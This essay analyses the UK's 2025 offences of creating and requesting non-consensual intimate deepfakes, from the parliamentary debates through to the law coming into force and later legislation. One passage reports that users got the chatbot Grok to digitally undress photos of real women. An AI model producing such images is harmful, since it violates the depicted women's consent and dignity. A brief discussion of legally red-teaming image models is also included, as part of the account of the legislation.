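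For the ex-partner and the stranger, the two amendments differ only in what prosecutors must prove. The gap is in cases where someone makes a deepfake as a joke. Sackman said that the government's offence included making one "for a joke to humiliate someone", but that describes a joke whose maker wanted the woman to feel humiliated. Someone who made the image to entertain his friends, and assumed she would never hear of it, could truthfully say he had neither of the required purposes.

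That gap also provides the best argument for an intent requirement, which would have allowed satire or art that was neither sexual in purpose nor meant to hurt. Owen's amendment left such cases to the reasonable excuse defence, which the accused must prove.

The government's humiliation offence was stricter on consent than anything Owen proposed, because it had no exception for a maker who reasonably but mistakenly believed the person had consented. Such a case is plausible. Browne had asked Ponsonby in December whether any woman would ever consent to a sexually explicit deepfake, and Ponsonby, after checking with his officials, thought it unwise to assume that none would.

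### Why ministers changed their minds

The government's amendment lasted less than a week. On 26 January the Sunday Times reported that ministers would drop the intent requirement. Two days later, according to Parallel Parliament, Ponsonby moved the amendment only so that he could withdraw it. He promised a replacement that would make it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The offence would have "no additional intent element" and would use the same definition of an intimate image as the sharing offence. He also promised that the government would find a way to criminalise requests.

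Ponsonby said that ministers had listened to peers and stakeholders and had "considered additional evidence", but he did not identify the evidence, which probably concerned human rights. SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, says in *Government Makes Surprise U-Turn Around Problematic Protections Against ‘Deepfakes’* that the government had first rejected Owen's approach over concerns about freedom of expression. In *Unfounded human rights concerns thwart protection from deepfake pornography*, an article for a Conservative lawyers' group, Sadler also blamed misplaced worries about the European Convention on Human Rights.

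McGlynn (2025), in *Victory for Consent-Based Deepfake Abuse Law*, says her briefing on this question "helped persuade the Government". Browne gave her account some support when he told the Lords that her briefing paper for the debate had significantly affected people he would not name. Kidron also thanked Sackman for agreeing to look "again and again" at intent and consent in a meeting with peers.

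Ministers also had a practical reason to give way, since they would very likely have lost a vote in the Lords. Labour had no majority there, and Owen's amendment was co-signed by Browne (Labour), Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) and Kidron (independent). The Conservative front bench also supported her. Owen told Ponsonby that she would call a vote unless he gave her the assurances she wanted.

Campaigners outside Parliament, including #NotYourPorn, had been making the same demand for months, and the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government U-turn on deepfakes offence* (2025) welcomed the reported change. But ministers already knew about that demand when they published their amendment on 22 January. The approaching vote, together with legal arguments that made it easier to concede, more likely changed their minds within days. The public evidence does not show which of these two mattered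 more.

Owen's bill had its third reading on 7 February 2025. Ponsonby praised her but said the government still could not support it, because ministers were adding a creation offence to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Owen thanked the campaigners and said she was optimistic that the government had accepted the content of her bill "in a different format", but she still wanted ministers to legislate on semen images. The Lords passed Owen's bill and sent it to the Commons, but it did not become an Act. By 5 May 2026, when UK Parliament last updated the bill's page, the creation offence had been in force for three months under the government's legislation.

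## The offences enacted in 2025 and how they came into force

Ponsonby's promised amendment came before the Lords on 5 February 2025 and made the offence depend only on lack of consent. Peers and ministers argued for three more months about requests, excuses and punishment before agreeing on what is now section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 138 added four sections, 66E to 66H, to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which already contained the sharing offences.

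### Creating an image

Under section 66E, prosecutors must prove four things:

1. The accused created the image intentionally.
2. It is a purported intimate image of another person, who appears in it to be an adult.
3. That person did not consent to its creation.
4. The accused did not reasonably believe that they consented.

A purported intimate image looks like a photograph or film of someone in an intimate state, but at least part of it is fake. The definition therefore covers images made by nudification apps, but not cartoons or pencil drawings. Whether the person counts as an adult depends on how old they look in the image, not how old they really are. In deciding whether the accused reasonably believed there was consent, a court must consider any steps the accused took to find out, and never having asked will count against them.

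Section 66E uses the sharing offences' wider definition of an "intimate state", whereas new clause 86 of 2024 covered only sexual images and nudity. Ponsonby explained in speeches collected in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* that this adds images of people in their underwear or using a toilet. The offence therefore covers some images that few people would call sexually explicit, such as a fake photograph of a man in boxer shorts. The wider definition also closes the emoji loophole that McGlynn and Toparlak had found in the 2024 clause.

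The section makes an exception for edits that reveal nothing new. Someone who brightens or crops a real topless photograph has not created a purported intimate image. The exception does not apply if they remove more clothing or add a second person.

### Asking someone else to make one

The friend who posted Jodie's clothed pictures on forums could leave strangers to make the deepfakes, and those strangers might be anonymous or live in a country where making them was legal. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records that Owen asked campaigners for examples of requests for deepfakes and read some of the milder ones to the Lords. One man wanted a woman "done" partly because she had a big ego "and this will humble her".

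Ponsonby first answered, on 28 January, that once creating a deepfake became a crime, the Serious Crime Act 2007 would automatically make it a crime to encourage or assist someone to create one in England and Wales. He accepted that a gap might remain where the creator was abroad, but warned that special offences of encouragement were very rare and could have unintended consequences.

Lord Browne thought this misunderstood the proposal. In Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025), he compared it to prosecuting a drug importer who phones a supplier in Colombia to order cocaine. The importer commits a crime in Britain by placing the order, so convicting him does not require extending British law to Colombia. Durham University says that the government changed its approach after a briefing on this question from McGlynn and her colleague Gemma Davies, a specialist in cross-border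 crime.

By then ministers had agreed to create an offence covering requests, but they wanted to add it later, in the Commons. Owen instead moved her own wording on 5 February, printed in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Third Reading*, and Ponsonby let it through because of the strength of feeling in the Lords. The Commons then replaced it with a longer government version. According to Westminster Brief, Sir Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, told MPs that there had been doubt about whether Owen's version worked in law and that he thought she agreed the new one was better.

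Section 66F makes it an offence to intentionally request a purported intimate image of another adult without that person's consent to the request, or a reasonable belief that they consent. The request can be a message to one person or a post that anybody can read. It is a crime even if nobody makes the image, and wherever the recipients of the request are. Accepting an offer counts as a request, and so does asking for a particular detail in an image that someone else has ordered, which matters on forums where several men add instructions to the same thread.

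Someone who did today what Jodie's friend did would commit the offence by posting the request, before any stranger replied. Elena Michael of #NotYourPorn said the law had been "crafted from Jodie's experience", which is most clearly true of this offence. Section 66F is less useful against someone who types a prompt into an image generator, because it concerns requests made to people. Prosecutors would more naturally treat that user as the image's creator.

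### The reasonable excuse defence

Both offences allow a defence of reasonable excuse, which the Act does not define. The accused must show that they more likely than not had such an excuse, a standard known as the balance of probabilities.

Owen's own bill had contained the same defence, and Browne had spoken in favour of it as recently as January. Lord Pannick made it controversial on 28 January, when he asked Ponsonby for an example of someone who had made such an image without consent, or a reasonable belief in it, but had a good excuse. He said he could not think of one. A week later the Lords voted by 318 to 130 to remove the defence from the creation offence. The Northern Times' *Lords inflict two defeats on Government over new deepfake porn offence* quotes his argument that the defence was "wrong in principle", because Parliament would be saying that such conduct could be excusable.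 He also expected defendants to waste the court's time, and distress victims, with excuses such as "I was only having a laugh".

The government restored the defence in the Commons in March. Bryant (2025) justified it most fully in *Response to the letter dated 28 February*, a letter to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Bryant first argues that the offence is broad enough to cover satire, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. If a professional artist made a realistic picture of a politician on the toilet, the picture would be intimate in law without being sexual. The artist could not claim to have believed that the politician consented, since the targets of satire seldom do. A conviction might then be a disproportionate interference with free expression. It would also be odd, because the sharing offence already has a reasonable excuse defence, so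 the artist might commit a crime by making the picture but not by publishing it.

Owen replied with advice from Pannick. Ministers had accepted elsewhere that prosecutors' discretion could keep an offence compatible with the Convention. The Human Rights Act 1998 also requires courts to interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights where they can, so an artist could rely on Article 10 without a special defence. Bryant answered that a decision to prosecute is very hard to challenge, and that a court should decide in public whether political satire is criminal. That is a good reason to have some defence, because an artist should be able to tell from the statute whether a picture is legal, without having to trust a prosecutor.

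That reason is weaker for a defence with no stated limits. Owen proposed replacing the defence with two specific ones, one for political satire and one for testing the safeguards of AI systems. Both matched the government's own examples. Ponsonby refused, saying that nobody could foresee every use of the technology and that narrower defences would still be open to legal challenge. But satire was the only protected expression he described. Baroness Cash, a Conservative with some sympathy for the Article 10 argument, also thought the defence too broad, as Parallel Parliament records. She asked for prosecutors to publish guidance limiting its use.

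Whether satire counts as a reasonable excuse probably depends on how sexual the image is. The artist with the toilet picture has a good chance of succeeding with that defence. If the same artist showed the politician having sex, the government thinks a reasonable excuse would be "extremely unlikely". A man who makes a nude deepfake of a colleague and calls it satire would have to produce evidence, and the court would decide whether it was satire.

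The other example is a developer who tests whether an image model will refuse to produce illegal pictures, known as red-teaming. Bryant wrote that this necessarily involves trying to make the model produce them. Owen asked why companies could not test with pictures of people who had consented, and called the alternative "deeply unethical". She is right about most tests, and a developer who follows her advice commits no offence and so doesn't need a defence. There may be exceptions. A filter that blocks requests about particular celebrities is hard to test without using their names, and few celebrities will consent. A developer in that position would have a plausible excuse, but would be wise to record why consenting subjects were unsuitable and what happened to any images the model produced.

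The case for extending the defence to requests was weaker. Ponsonby conceded that requests did not raise the Article 10 problem, and relied instead on consistency between the two offences and the needs of undercover police officers. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, pointed out that Parliament had already passed a law letting the authorities approve crimes by undercover agents in advance.

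Owen accepted a compromise in May. She did not want the bill to carry an official warning that it might breach the Convention, because abusers could use the warning to contest their prosecutions. She agreed to leave the defence in place, and in return ministers must review how it works for both offences. They must publish the results within two years of the law taking effect, by 5 February 2028. She worried that if the review found abusers were escaping justice, there might be no suitable bill for fixing the problem.

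### Punishment, seizure and time limits

The maximum penalty for either offence is currently six months in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. The government had wanted only a fine, as in the 2024 clause, but the Lords voted 302 to 132 to allow prison and the Act kept it. Owen had said she was struggling to understand a legal system that punished fly-tipping more heavily than the violation of her consent. Ponsonby argued that prosecutors would very probably bring the charge together with sharing or threatening to share, which already carried prison sentences. But the new offence was needed mainly for cases in which the maker had done neither. Owen gave the example of a woman who knows that her partner has made a deepfake of her, and who could be afraid of him even if he never threatened to share it.

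Courts can also take the image from an offender, along with anything that contains it, such as a phone or laptop. If the offender was convicted of requesting an image, they can take any intimate fake of the victim that he received as a result of the request, even if it was not what he had asked for. But Owen told the Lords that, according to 2023 research by Refuge, only 3% of convictions for image-based abuse led to the offender losing the images. Ponsonby agreed that courts had not used this power as much as they could.

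Prosecutors must bring the charge both within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence to justify a prosecution. If a man makes a deepfake on 1 March 2026, the woman it depicts discovers it on 1 September 2027, and prosecutors have enough evidence on 10 January 2028, they have until 9 July 2028 to charge him. Under the ordinary six-month rule for minor offences, the deadline would have passed about a year before she discovered the image.

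Owen's January proposal would have started the six months when the victim found out. In this example, prosecutors would have had until about the end of February 2028, seven weeks after they had their evidence. The enacted rule gives slow investigations more time, and it also works where the victim never learns of the image. But if the woman did not see the deepfake until April 2029, it would be too late to prosecute under the Act, whereas Owen's rule would have given prosecutors another six months.

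### The delay and the Grok scandal

The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, but section 138 could not take effect until a minister signed regulations. In July the Ministry of Justice said in a written answer that this would happen "in due course". Ministers made four sets of regulations that year, which brought many other parts of the Act into force but not section 138. Asked why, Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, said in a written answer in January 2026 that the criminal justice system had needed time to prepare.

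By then there was a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users were asking it to alter photographs of real women, and requests to put them in bikinis had gone viral. On 15 January Alex Davies-Jones, the minister for victims, signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, and the offences took effect 21 days later, the standard interval for new crimes. In a letter to the Commons Justice Committee that day, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, Davies-Jones (2026) referred to "intense public concern in recent weeks" but did not mention Grok. Preparation may well account for some of the delay, but the timing suggests that public anger ended it.

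Because of the delay, the new offences do not apply to anything done before 6 February 2026. A man who used Grok to digitally undress a colleague in a photo in January 2026 could be guilty of sharing the image, but not of creating it.

The End Violence Against Women Coalition said that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images, but gave no source for the number. In the same statement, it also gave 3 million as the number of women and children affected, and then as the number of women. One user can make many images of the same woman, so the number of images does not establish the number of victims.

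The coalition also acknowledged that the new law might not have covered basic requests for bikini images, which were part of the scandal that hastened the law. The definition of an intimate state includes underwear, but a plain picture of someone in a bikini may fall outside it. Transparent clothing or a sexual act would probably bring the image within the offence.

### The petition and later legislation

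On the day the offences took effect, the campaigners delivered their petition to Downing Street. Some of its demands, including better civil remedies and a commission for online harms, dated from 2024. Others were new or more specific. The campaigners wanted orders that would force websites and perpetrators to remove images within 48 hours, and they wanted the government to block foreign sites that refused to comply. They also asked for a real ban on nudification tools, a compulsory code of practice for platforms, and a definition of "intimate" that took account of culture and religion, since a picture of a woman without her hijab can put her in danger. McGlynn, who attended the delivery, listed effective enforcement of the new offence among the priorities.

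Ten months later, it is unclear whether prosecutors have charged anyone under section 66E or 66F. Magistrates hear these cases, often with no reporter present, so charges may have gone unreported. A prominent case from July 2026 relied on older law because the crimes took place in 2023 and 2024, too early for the new sections to apply. 2KBW's *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* (2026) describes a man who posted fakes of women he knew and encouraged others online to harass one of them. He received 40 months in prison for sharing intimate images for sexual gratification and for encouraging an offence.

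The government took up two of the outstanding issues in its Crime and Policing Bill. On 23 February 2026 it proposed amendments that would make it an offence to make or supply a tool for generating purported intimate images (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum*, 2026). Liability would be strict, so prosecutors would not have to prove what the supplier intended, only that a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied for that use. Suppliers would have a defence if they proved they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. That wording fits a dedicated nudification app better than a general chatbot such as Grok, because most people would not say that the chatbot's purpose was to make intimate images.

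A second amendment dealt with semen images, which Owen had been trying to outlaw since 2024. It would criminalise sharing these images but not creating them.

The bill had become the Crime and Policing Act 2026 by late May, when Kingsley Napley (2026) described its new offences of taking intimate images without consent and copying images that the sender had meant to be seen only briefly. The government had proposed the offences on nudification tools and semen images, so they probably passed too. However, the February memorandum does not show their final wording or whether they are in force. It also does not cover 48-hour removal, so the outcome of that demand remains uncertain.
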